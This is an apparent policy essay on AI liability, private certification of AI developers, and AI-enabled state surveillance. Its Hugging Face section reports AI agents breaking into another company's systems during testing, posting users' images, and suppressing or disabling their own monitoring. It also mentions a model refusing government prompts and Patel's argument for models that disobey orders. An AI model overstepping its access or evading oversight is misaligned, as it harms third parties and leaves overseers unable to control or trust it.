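Ball's complaint about juries is more practical. Suppose a failing company tells its AI sales agents to be more aggressive, and one of them defames a competitor. The company, the start-up that built the agent and the developer of the underlying model might all share the blame, but the plaintiff's lawyer will go after whoever has the most money, which is usually the developer. The lawyer will ask whether the developer fully understands its model, and the developer will have to say no. Then the lawyer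 will present the developer's published safety policy as proof that it knew the risks. The jurors can see the injured person but not the millions who benefit a little from the technology. Outside investors, some of them foreign, may be paying for the lawsuit. If the plaintiff wins, a judge will have set national AI policy without a vote.

Most of this applies to drugs and cars too, and few free-market writers would abolish lawsuits over those. But the point about the safety policy is serious, and Ramakrishnan, from the opposite political side, has a similar worry. Ball has softened somewhat. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he writes that people who want liability to create a "race to the top" in safety "have a point". He would rather have private bodies certify developers, who would in return be protected from some lawsuits.

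Lyons objects to singling out AI. He argues that a job candidate rejected because of race suffers the same harm from a biased supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or a bad algorithm, so he sees no reason for the law to treat the algorithm more harshly. He expects special rules to scare companies away from AI even where it would be fairer than people, and to favour large firms that can afford lawyers and insurance. His examples are Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and New York City's on hiring tools, which require audits and paperwork. Weil could answer that strict liability for dangerous activities is an old general rule that already applies to blasting companies. Required insurance is harder to defend against Lyons's objection, because a start-up would struggle more than Google to afford it.

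The AI LEAD Act is the main federal bill in this area. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025 to let people sue AI developers under rules like those for defective products. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* objects that the bill would make companies pay when users do harm, and says Hawley would surely refuse to hold gun makers responsible for murders. It also criticizes the bill's strict liability for "unreasonably dangerous" AI. It quotes Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, who says the bill would have discouraged the experiments behind AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

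The gun comparison is fair, and courts have mostly taken the same view of people who sell dangerous things. The AlphaFold example is weaker, because it is hard to think who would have sued over a predicted protein shape or why a jury would have called it unreasonably dangerous. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to commit suicide is a much more likely target for a lawsuit, and in that case the "user" whom Reason wants to hold responsible is also the victim.

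Ramakrishnan makes what may be the best economic objection to strict liability. Suppose a user asks a model for code that is almost always harmless but that a criminal could use. If the developer must pay for any resulting crime but earns little from the harmless uses, it will make the model refuse. Customers and the people they help then lose the benefits of the code, and nobody can sue over that loss. Weil suggests subsidizing such benefits, which few libertarians will like, and Ramakrishnan adds that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision on this one request. *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (Logue, 2026) offers a test for deciding case by case. It argues that liability without fault makes sense only if the company can reduce the remaining risk and somebody can insure it. AI financial advice fails the test because nobody can insure against a market crash. Catastrophic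 risk meets only the first condition, since developers can reduce it but no insurer could pay for the worst cases.

### The Hugging Face breach in court

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 is close to the kind of warning accident that Weil's scheme depends on. Nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to break in, the damage was modest, and OpenAI could afford to pay for it.

Hugging Face was the most obvious victim. Shalev Hulio, who runs another AI company, writes in *Humans are Still Responsible When AI Causes Damage* (2026) that OpenAI has also notified dozens of other organizations about worrying activity by its models during training and testing, and has reported that agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. OpenAI says most of the cases it has found so far were of low severity. People and organizations not involved in any of these cases faced only a risk of harm.

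Hugging Face would have a difficult case. In 2003, California's supreme court ruled that Intel could not sue a former employee for trespass over mass emails he had sent through its system, because they had not damaged or slowed its computers. Ramakrishnan considers a model that repeatedly gets into a database without breaking anything, but forces the owner to spend heavily on understanding the threat. He concludes that tort law currently gives the owner no remedy. Anti-hacking statutes might provide one, but they generally require intent, and OpenAI's staff did not intend the break-in. The ChatGPT users have a privacy complaint, but the tort for publishing private facts requires at least recklessness. People who faced only a risk have suffered no injury that a tort court would recognize.

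The AI LEAD Act might not have helped either, since product liability usually applies only when a company has sold or distributed something, and OpenAI was testing its agents internally. Under Weil's scheme, Hugging Face would not have to prove carelessness, but the jury would have to decide how close the breach came to a catastrophe. Suppose the catastrophe would have cost $10 trillion and the breach was bound to happen. Expert witnesses could defend putting the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, in which case OpenAI would owe $10 million in punitive damages, or at one in 1,000, in which case it would owe $10 billion.

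In the biggest case so far, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance, a legal claim for conduct that endangers the public, by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, and that its promises about safety were deceptive. In the complaint, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He also alleges that OpenAI tested its technology knowing that it lacked adequate safeguards and monitoring (AFP, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

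This lawsuit is not the kind that makes liability attractive to libertarians, because Bonta is not seeking compensation for Hugging Face. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the practices he objects to. If he wins, a court will supervise an AI laboratory because of a risk to the public, which is close to what Ball fears from judges. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, and injured people are much easier to find in those cases. The deception claim is more conventional, since free-market writers generally agree that a company should not lie about its product.

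The suit also supports Ramakrishnan's argument about evidence. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites a research report in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. The company published both within about two months of the suit. Some lawyers at other laboratories may now advise their clients to publish less.

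A narrower law could do more for victims and alarm free-market readers less, though it would do little about a $10 trillion disaster. If an AI agent broke into someone's computers, whoever was running the agent would have to reimburse the victim for investigating and repairing the damage. Ball already accepts liability when a model escapes during testing. Lyons might object if the law applied only to AI, but a legislature could word it to cover any automated software.

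## Private certifiers in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Dean Ball does not trust either juries or regulators to decide whether an AI developer was careful enough. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), he proposed that competing private bodies set the standard instead, and that developers who meet it be protected from lawsuits over what their customers do with their models.

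Ball credits much of the idea to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In a 2023 paper on "regulatory markets", they proposed that governments license several private regulators in each field. Every company would have to pick one, but it could compare them on cost and efficiency, and switch. Ball's version would make certification voluntary. A developer that disliked all the certifiers could remain exposed to lawsuits, so his scheme would have to compete with existing law.

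### How the exchange would work

A legislature would create a commission to license the certifiers. Applicants would have to show technical and legal competence, and independence from the AI industry. Each certifier would then write its own safety and security standards and audit its clients once a year.

Victims could not sue a certified developer in tort for harm that someone else caused by misusing its model. They could still sue a criminal who used the model to defraud them. They could also sue the developer over its own use of a model, so the protection would not have covered OpenAI in the Hugging Face breach. Civil-rights and consumer-protection laws would still apply. In a shorter version for Hyperdimensional, Ball proposed protection from all tort claims, which is much harder to defend.

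The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent (extremely careless), so it would mainly shield developers from liability for ordinary carelessness. The certifier could also withdraw protection from a developer that broke its standards. If the certifier was negligent, for example by ignoring violations, the commission could revoke its license, and every company it had certified would lose protection.

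In Hyperdimensional, Ball imagines two developers, Ganthropic and BlopenAI, that share a lax certifier. Ganthropic releases a model without fixing a well-known security flaw, because the fix would use too much computing power, and an attacker steals the data of hundreds of millions of users. State attorneys general discover that the certifier had quietly let Ganthropic skip some requirements. The certifier loses its license and both developers lose their protection. BlopenAI did nothing wrong and can go to another certifier, but Ganthropic may struggle to find one that will take it.

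Ball would also accept a limit on the protection. Above $500 million in damage, or some number of deaths, the protection might weaken to a presumption that the developer had been careful, or end altogether. He treats this limit as optional, but it matters a great deal for catastrophic risk. Without a limit, the scheme removes ordinary liability for the largest misuse disasters, which Ball later said companies have too little incentive to prevent, so the certifier's standards would have to supply the whole incentive.

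### Why not an agency or the courts?

Ball's case against an agency uses arguments about knowledge and incentives that free-market readers already know. He expects that overseeing AI will require using AI, and government adopts new technology slowly. Congress may also underfund an agency even when both parties support its work. Ball's example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the popular export controls on AI chips with outdated computers and too little money. He concedes that the American and British AI safety institutes have hired good people, so his complaint is more about budgets and equipment than talent.

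He worries that other groups, not only AI companies, could capture a regulator. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media firms all stand to lose business to AI, and a single agency would give them one place to lobby for delay. They might ask it to require that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with their work. With several certifiers, no single office could grant such a request, though a legislature still could.

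Courts are slow and unpredictable. Most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so they produce no precedent, and juries award very different sums for similar injuries. Ball adds that only about half the money awarded reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries. But that program pays people who give up their lawsuits, while Ball's scheme has no fund, so someone ruined by a careless developer's customer might get nothing. A follower of Rothbard may not mind, since on that view the criminal, rather than the developer, owes the victim compensation. Libertarians who think people should pay for the harm they help cause have good reason to object.

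### What happened to SB 813

In 2025, California State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, a bill based on this idea. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the bill, but wrote that he had no role in drafting it. The bill changed a lot before it passed.

| Version | Who would oversee the certifiers | What a certificate would do in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The attorney general | Defeat any injury or property claim, except for intentional misconduct |
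| After April 2025 | The attorney general | Create a presumption of care that the victim could rebut |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | Give no protection |
| Law of September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | Serve as evidence |

The first version of SB 813 gave much broader protection from lawsuits than Ball's paper proposed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving software but sends the cars out anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the developer. Ball's exception for recklessness would probably have let them sue.

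Business groups and trial lawyers, who usually disagree about lawsuits, both opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce thought terms such as "heightened care" were too vague. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that companies could already tell a court that they had met a good standard, and that victims should not lose their rights if the standard was bad. The California Senate Judiciary Committee reported that Fathom believed only a handful of organizations, including itself, could qualify as certifiers. Public choice economists would see this as an example of an organization lobbying for a market it hopes to enter.

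Even after the legal protection was removed from the bill, the Chamber objected that no seven commissioners could know enough to judge standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). This objection is close to Hayek's argument. Legislators later dropped the commission. LegiScan's *CA SB813* records that the final bill passed the Assembly 67 to 6 and the Senate 39 to 0.

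The law gives the agency until January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations". Developers don't have to hire one. An audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). California therefore kept the private certifiers but dropped the protection from lawsuits that Ball proposed in exchange, so its results will be weak evidence of whether his offer would have worked.

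### Later bills made verification compulsory

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026, requiring large frontier developers to hire outside auditors every year. Virginia only ordered a study of independent verification, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). DLA Piper also describes a federal draft from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan that would have required large frontier developers to hire verifiers licensed by a federal office.

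Obernolte introduced a narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026 (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Its strictest duty would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to choose a licensed verifier to report every six months on whether its safety practices were adequate. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines adequate practices as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Free-market economists should like that test, although verifiers would find it very hard to apply.

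Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation supports the bill because it leaves technical standards out of the statute and creates "a free market of verifiers and auditors". In that market, the largest developers could choose a verifier but could not decline to have one. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A libertarian could therefore accept Ball's voluntary exchange without accepting this bill.

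### The FINRA comparison

The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed the early version of the bill because it was voluntary, rewarded companies for acting early and might avert heavier regulation. The article also warned that certifiers could gain coercive power over time.

The Reason Foundation commentary uses the example of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA grew out of voluntary associations, which the federal government gradually gave power to make and enforce rules. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against FINRA in a dispute over expelling a brokerage without adequate government oversight. The commentary concludes that California's certifiers could face similar challenges if they gained enforcement powers without clear limits.

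FINRA is a poor model for a market in private certifiers, because brokers have almost no alternative to it. Ball has cited it as a success, but when a forum writer asked him for an example with real competition, he chose London's Alternative Investment Market. A company that lists its shares there must retain one of several competing advisers, which confirms that the company meets the rules and reports breaches. This market is closer to what Ball has in mind, though a failed listing mostly hurts people who chose to buy the shares.

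### Would certifiers compete by being lenient?

Before 2008, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the mortgage securities they were selling, and could switch agencies. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Ratings were valuable partly because government rules required many investors to hold highly rated securities, so even a careless rating helped a bank sell its securities. A certificate that blocks lawsuits would have the same defect, because one from a lenient certifier would protect its holder in court as well as one from a strict certifier.

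Ball answers that developers will avoid a lenient certifier because they could lose their protection if it loses its license. That depends on how much they would save by using it and how much they would lose if its license were revoked. Suppose protection saves a developer $200 million a year, and certification costs $150 million with a strict certifier but $50 million with a lenient one (all invented figures). The lenient one saves $100 million. If revocation would leave the developer unprotected for a year, the strict certifier is the better deal only if the lenient one's chance of losing its license is more than 50 percentage points higher. If an innocent developer can find a new certifier in three months, as BlopenAI presumably could, it would lose only $50 million, and even certain revocation would not deter it from using the lenient certifier.

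Ball also expects certification to improve a developer's reputation with corporate customers. That would give developers a reason to prefer a strict certifier, but only if customers can tell which certifiers are strict. Government may also hesitate to revoke a certifier's license when several leading companies, some of them blameless, depend on it for protection. None of the three big credit rating agencies lost its federal recognition after 2008.

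The small number of customers makes this worse. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If three certifiers divided them, each would have one or two frontier clients, and refusing to certify one could cost a certifier half its income or more. California's new law forbids certifiers from accepting fees that depend on the result, which stops a company from buying a pass outright, but the company can still hire a different certifier the next year. Ball suggests making certifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many staff come from the industry, but neither measure reduces the certifier's own dependence on its clients. One forum writer proposed that certifiers post a large bond that they would forfeit for negligence, which would be a useful addition and fits free-market principles well.

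Another good idea in the FRONTIER Act is to revoke a verifier's license if the models it assessed turn out to be inadequately safe, unless the verifier identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to carry out. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems in writing.

The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are so few laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch. A piece in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, argues that adequate tests don't exist yet and that licensing private verifiers would attract the money and talent to invent them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) also says that tests which reliably measure what assessors want are "notoriously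 difficult" to build. This difficulty is a decent argument for paying people to develop tests, but it also counts against Ball's exchange for now, because developers would receive legal protection for passing tests that cannot yet show a model is safe.

### Leicht's critique

In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, the policy writer Anton Leicht shares Ball's preference for markets but doubts the scheme's incentives. Developers would accept the offer only if they feared lawsuits, a threat Leicht calls "quasi-coercive". In the example above, if a legislature reformed tort law so that expected claims fell from $200 million to $40 million, no developer would pay even the lenient certifier's $50 million. Supporters of the scheme would therefore have a reason to keep tort law bad, which would continue to hurt companies in other new industries.

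Ball replied that he "rejects the casino" of seemingly random liability. Leicht answered that the scheme preserves the casino in order to drive people out of it. Leicht's argument is stronger. Ball can rightly say that developers already face this liability whether or not anyone adopts his plan, so an exit makes them no worse off, but that doesn't answer the point about reform.

Leicht also imagines a developer that believes its next model will transform the world. Such a developer may care little about lawsuits that would arrive years later, so it could leave the scheme before release, when oversight matters most. Government would then need its own experts to step in, but it might have let that expertise decline while private certifiers did the routine work. Compulsory verification, as in the FRONTIER Act, prevents developers from leaving but removes the voluntary choice that made the idea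 attractive to libertarians.

Government would keep considerable control even over the voluntary version, because nobody could certify without its license. Ball tries to limit that control by denying the commission broad rulemaking power and confining its review mainly to technical competence. Leicht points out that officials may treat frontier models as national-security secrets. They could exempt favoured developers from private oversight, or require certifiers to meet security standards so expensive that few could enter the market. If only a handful of organizations are qualified, officials could decide who oversees the industry by rejecting two or three applications.

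## AI as a tool of state surveillance and coercion

Fear of government power is usually a reason to oppose AI rules, but it can also be a reason to support some of them, because AI may help officials control everyone else. Readers who dismiss rogue machines as science fiction may still worry about a government that can read every message its citizens send.

### The cost of watching everyone

In the past, a government needed many people to watch its whole population. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time staff in the late 1980s, in a country of roughly 16 million. Another 1% of the population were informants, according to the blog post *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026).

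A language model can now do much of the reading. Suppose each person sends 100 texts, emails and posts a day, each 50 tokens long, or nearly 40 words (tokens are the word fragments that models process). Suppose also that the model costs 10 cents per million tokens. *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), gives that price for a fairly good open model, which anyone can download and run.

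| | East Germany, 16 million people | United States, 340 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff, at the Stasi's ratio | 90,000 | 1.9 million |
| Informants, at 1% | 160,000 | 3.4 million |
| Messages sent in a year | 584 billion | 12.4 trillion |
| Yearly cost of having a model read them all | $2.9 million | $62 million |

The cost for the United States comes to less than 20 cents a person, and the same money would pay about 620 officials $100,000 each. Collecting and storing the messages would add to the cost, but even a total a hundred times higher would be only about $18 a person.

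Checking false alarms would probably cost more. Americans would send 34 billion messages a day, so a model that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would raise 3.4 million false alarms a day. If each officer could dismiss 200 a day, the government would need 17,000 officers, less than 1% of the 1.9 million in the table. The comparison is rough, because the Stasi's staff also followed and interrogated people, and its informants reported conversations that nobody had written down. A government that mainly wants to frighten people may not bother to check the alarms.

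Patel does a similar calculation for America's 100 million security cameras. If a model processes one frame from each camera every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens per frame, the cost is about $30 billion a year. He expects the price of a given level of AI ability to keep falling tenfold every year, which would cut the annual cost to $300 million within two years. That forecast may be wrong, but reading the messages is already cheap at today's price.

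Computers have been able to search messages for keywords for decades. The Argument, an online magazine, points out that AI systems can also work out what the information means. A model that had read a sender's earlier messages might recognize that "the picnic on Saturday" referred to a protest, which a keyword search for "protest" would miss.

### Officials can refuse orders

A government also needs people to act on what it learns, and they sometimes refuse. Patel cites the East German border guards who would not shoot at the crowds on the night the Berlin Wall fell, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who broke protocol by not reporting a warning of American missiles that he judged to be a false alarm. Patel expects AI to make up 99% of the workforce in the military, government and private companies within 20 years. If those systems obey every order, a ruler will no longer need the consent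 of guards and clerks.

Models do refuse some requests today. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that in 2025 a commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with the government so the agency could use the model for its mission. That was a sensible fix, but it shows that a model's refusals depend on whoever controls the model.

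Many AI safety researchers want models that reliably do what people intend, but Patel observes that if they succeed, the result could be an army of extremely obedient employees. He would prefer models to have a robust moral sense of their own, with rival companies offering different versions of it. He admits that "one person's virtue is another person's misalignment", and a model that can disobey a tyrant's orders can also disobey legitimate ones.

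### Gaps in American law

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and usually requires police to get a warrant. Under the third-party doctrine, people can lose this protection for records they share with a company, such as a bank or phone carrier. The Supreme Court protected some phone-location records in 2018, so Patel's claim in March 2026 that Americans had no Fourth Amendment protection at all for data they share with companies was too broad even then.

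The court went further on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a bank robbery had used a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on phones that were near a certain place at a certain time. They had asked for only two hours of data, according to ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026). The justices ruled 6–3 that obtaining this location data is a search, even though Google held the records, as WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) explains. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

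*Chatrie* limits what the government can force a company to hand over, but agencies can also buy data. App and game developers sell their users' locations to data brokers, and the FBI can buy this data without a warrant. The newsletter This Week in Security calls this legally doubtful but predicts it will continue until the Supreme Court or Congress stops it. *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning* (Lopez, 2026) warns that without legislation, the ruling may be the high point of digital privacy.

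A free-market reader may ask why the government shouldn't buy personal data that any advertiser can buy. One reason is that the government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people. Another is that the warrant requirement means little if an agency can buy the data instead of getting a warrant.

Some members of both parties want to close this gap. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, called the purchases "an outrageous end run around the Fourth Amendment" and said AI made them particularly dangerous, according to Developments Today's *The Loophole at the Heart of American Surveillance*. Representative Warren Davidson, a Republican, helped reintroduce a bill that would require a warrant. The Brennan Center for Justice (2026), which supports such bills, cites polling in which 80% of Americans agreed.

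Congress had a chance to limit agencies' purchases of data in 2026, when Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act came up for renewal. Section 702 lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, and they also pick up Americans' messages. In June, Rand Paul and Mike Lee were among seven Republican senators who voted against taking up a three-year extension, according to the Washington Examiner's *Seven Republicans vote against FISA extension after bipartisan plan blows up* (2026). Democrats opposed it mostly because of President Trump's choice of intelligence chief. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* reports that Section 702 lapsed on June 12 and that Congress had enacted no limit on buying data.

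### The Department of War and Anthropic

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, had a contract dispute that was partly over surveillance. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the department still awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

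That fall, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

A promise to stay within the law may do little to protect people. *All Lawful Use* points out that the department can change many of the relevant rules itself. Patel recalls that the National Security Agency once used a law covering records "relevant" to an investigation to collect records of practically every American phone call.

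The department was also reasonably concerned that it might come to depend on a supplier that could cut it off. Patel compares this to Elon Musk reserving the right to withdraw Starlink, a satellite internet service, from any war that Congress had not authorized. Patel says he would probably have rejected Anthropic's terms himself.

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree, instead of simply ending the contract. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On deadline day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on March 3. It relied partly on a memo in which Under Secretary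 Emil Michael called Anthropic hostile, yet the next day Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for public criticism and denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. Lin also blocked Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors, but stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

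The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. The majority rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim and accepted that an overly restricted model might fail during a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Much depended on the word "manipulate", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) from CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. The majority took the word to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", so Anthropic's motives did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had written the law to stop deliberate, deceptive sabotage. Under the majority's reading, a company can count as a security risk for openly enforcing its own contract.

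On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree.

Several free-market groups and writers sided with Anthropic. The Cato Institute joined a brief with free-speech and digital-rights groups, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation filed its own, and Dean Ball and Patel signed a third. In *2023*, an essay on why he is neither a "doomer" nor an "anti-doomer", Ball describes drawing "a firm line in the sand" against some of the government's actions toward the AI industry. In October, Londoño (2026) wrote for Cato in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's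 power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits.

Other writers on the right disagreed. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses. Libertarians can accept that the department needs reliable suppliers and still object to what it did. Hegseth's order would have stopped military suppliers from trading with Anthropic even on work unrelated to the military.

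### Limits on the state or on developers?

Fear of surveillance is a strong argument for limiting how the government uses AI. Congress can require officials to get a warrant before they run a model over everybody's messages or buy the data. Such a law restricts only the state, so even a strict follower of the non-aggression principle can support it. Its main weakness is that officials may reinterpret or ignore it, as they did with the law on phone records, so a company's right to refuse a government contract is a useful second protection.

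The case for limiting private development is much weaker, because it holds only if development gives the state a tool it would not otherwise have. Anyone can already download the model used in the message calculation, so restricting future models would not make that kind of surveillance harder. Patel expects open models to match today's best within about a year, so he thinks companies' refusals will not constrain the state for long.

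Development matters more for abilities that don't exist yet, such as replacing most soldiers and police officers. Someone who thinks frontier companies are about to build those abilities, and that the state will take them, has a reason to want the companies to slow down. But the slowdown would also have to cover government laboratories. Otherwise, the state could become the only owner of advanced AI, which Ball calls "the ultimate dystopia to avoid" in Hyperdimensional.

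### Patel's warning about safety powers

Patel thinks that supporters of AI safety rules, including Anthropic, have been naive about who will enforce them. He argues that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security" are so vague that a law built on them would hand a power-hungry leader "a fully loaded bazooka". Officials could call a model manipulative because it criticizes the president's tariffs, or ban a model that refuses to help with surveillance on the grounds that a machine with its own sense of right and wrong is an "autonomy risk". He would rather ban specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and pass laws against government abuse of AI.

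Supporters of safety rules can reply that the government threatened Anthropic using procurement and emergency powers it already had, so refusing to pass an AI safety law would not have protected the company. But Patel argues from the same facts that a government willing to misuse unrelated laws should not get one designed for AI. Both points are fair, and which matters more for a given rule depends on what it would let officials do.

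Careful drafting would help, but the appeals court's reading of "manipulate" shows that judges may defer to the government even when Congress has defined a term. It is safer not to give officials the power to forbid. An official who can only require a company to publish its test results has much less power to abuse than one who can suspend a model, which the FRONTIER Act would allow.

Ball expects the state to intervene whatever happens, which is partly why he wants private certifiers. He quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who wants governments to have "some control, and the feeling of control, but not too much control". Patel accepts that some regulation is probably inevitable and that it could help companies adopt costly safeguards together, but he says he doesn't know how to design an agency that a despot could not use.

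Some safety advocates also want to reduce the risk of surveillance. In January 2026, Amodei called for limits on AI within democracies to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* suggests tracking mass surveillance much like the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons. Critics accuse safety advocates of hypocrisy over the dispute. The podcaster Robert Wiblin replies that most people would have accepted it if the government had simply ended Anthropic's contract.

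### Huemer's case for tyranny

In *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), Michael Huemer, a libertarian philosopher at the University of Colorado, reluctantly argues that preventing a catastrophe might itself require mass surveillance. Until recently, he had thought there were no very strong arguments against libertarianism.

Huemer reasons that technology keeps getting more powerful and cheaper to use, and that people can nearly always use it to do harm. A jet that carries passengers across an ocean can also destroy a skyscraper. If the trend continues, one person will eventually be able to destroy everything at little cost. He gives the example of a cheap genetic-engineering device that could produce either a very cute kitten or a virus as contagious as Covid-19 and as deadly as AIDS. Most people would never make the virus, but at least one of the world's 8 billion people would.

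Huemer also estimates that humanity could have 100 trillion future members, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives. Broughel's complaint about Pascal's mugging applies to that calculation. But the rest of the argument doesn't depend on the calculation, because killing the 8 billion people now alive would be bad enough.

Huemer considers three responses. Governments could restrict only the most dangerous technologies, as they do with nuclear weapons, but may not be able to identify them all in advance. People could build defences, but destroying things is usually easier than protecting them. The last option is to monitor everyone all the time, especially government officials. He doesn't like this option and asks his readers for a better one.

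One reader answered that governments have historically been the most effective at destroying whole peoples, so a stronger state would add to the danger. Huemer agreed about the history but said it did not solve the problem of murderous individuals. Another reader proposed making sellers of dangerous technology liable for what buyers do with it, so that they would check their customers carefully. A third thought that genetic changes or better upbringing might make people less violent. Huemer replied that culture already makes murder rare, but not rare enough if everyone can destroy the world. The forum post *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* answers a similar argument by suggesting that governments could negotiate with groups that use threats of destruction to get something they want. That might work with some terrorists, but not with a person who wants everyone dead.

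Surveillance may not solve Huemer's problem either. If one person in a billion tried to destroy the world each year, there would be about eight attempts a year. A system that stops 99% of attempts would have only about a 45% chance of stopping all of them for ten years. For a 99% chance, it would have to stop about 99.99% of attempts. Unless the system was almost perfect, people would give up their privacy and it would still probably fail within a couple of decades.

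Supporters of AI safety rules can use Huemer's argument to defend early, narrow limits. If mass killing becomes easy because AI models help people do it, having a few companies test and secure their models, or even monitoring large computing facilities, is far less intrusive than watching 8 billion people. But these limits work only while a few companies control the dangerous ability. If Patel is right about open models, that control may last only about a year after a frontier company first develops the ability.

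## Using law to limit what the executive can do to AI companies

Patel is reluctant to give officials any safety law because he fears the state. Dean Ball shares that fear, but in *Before Leviathan Wakes* (Hyperdimensional, May 2026) he argues that people who distrust the government should write narrow rules themselves before it acts.

### Ball's four reasons

Ball gives four reasons for letting the state manage catastrophic misuse. Catastrophes are very bad, so having fewer of them would be better. National defense is a large part of why people have a state. Companies have too little incentive to prevent the largest losses, as in his $5 trillion example. Once a model can serve as a weapon, the security agencies will want to control it.

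Ball says the last reason may be the most important. It is also the only one that can persuade a reader who thinks the danger is exaggerated, because that reader only has to believe that officials will take it seriously. He expects officials to "go nuts" and keep the best models for themselves and whomever they consider worthy. The public would then lose the science and economic growth as well as its protection against tyranny.

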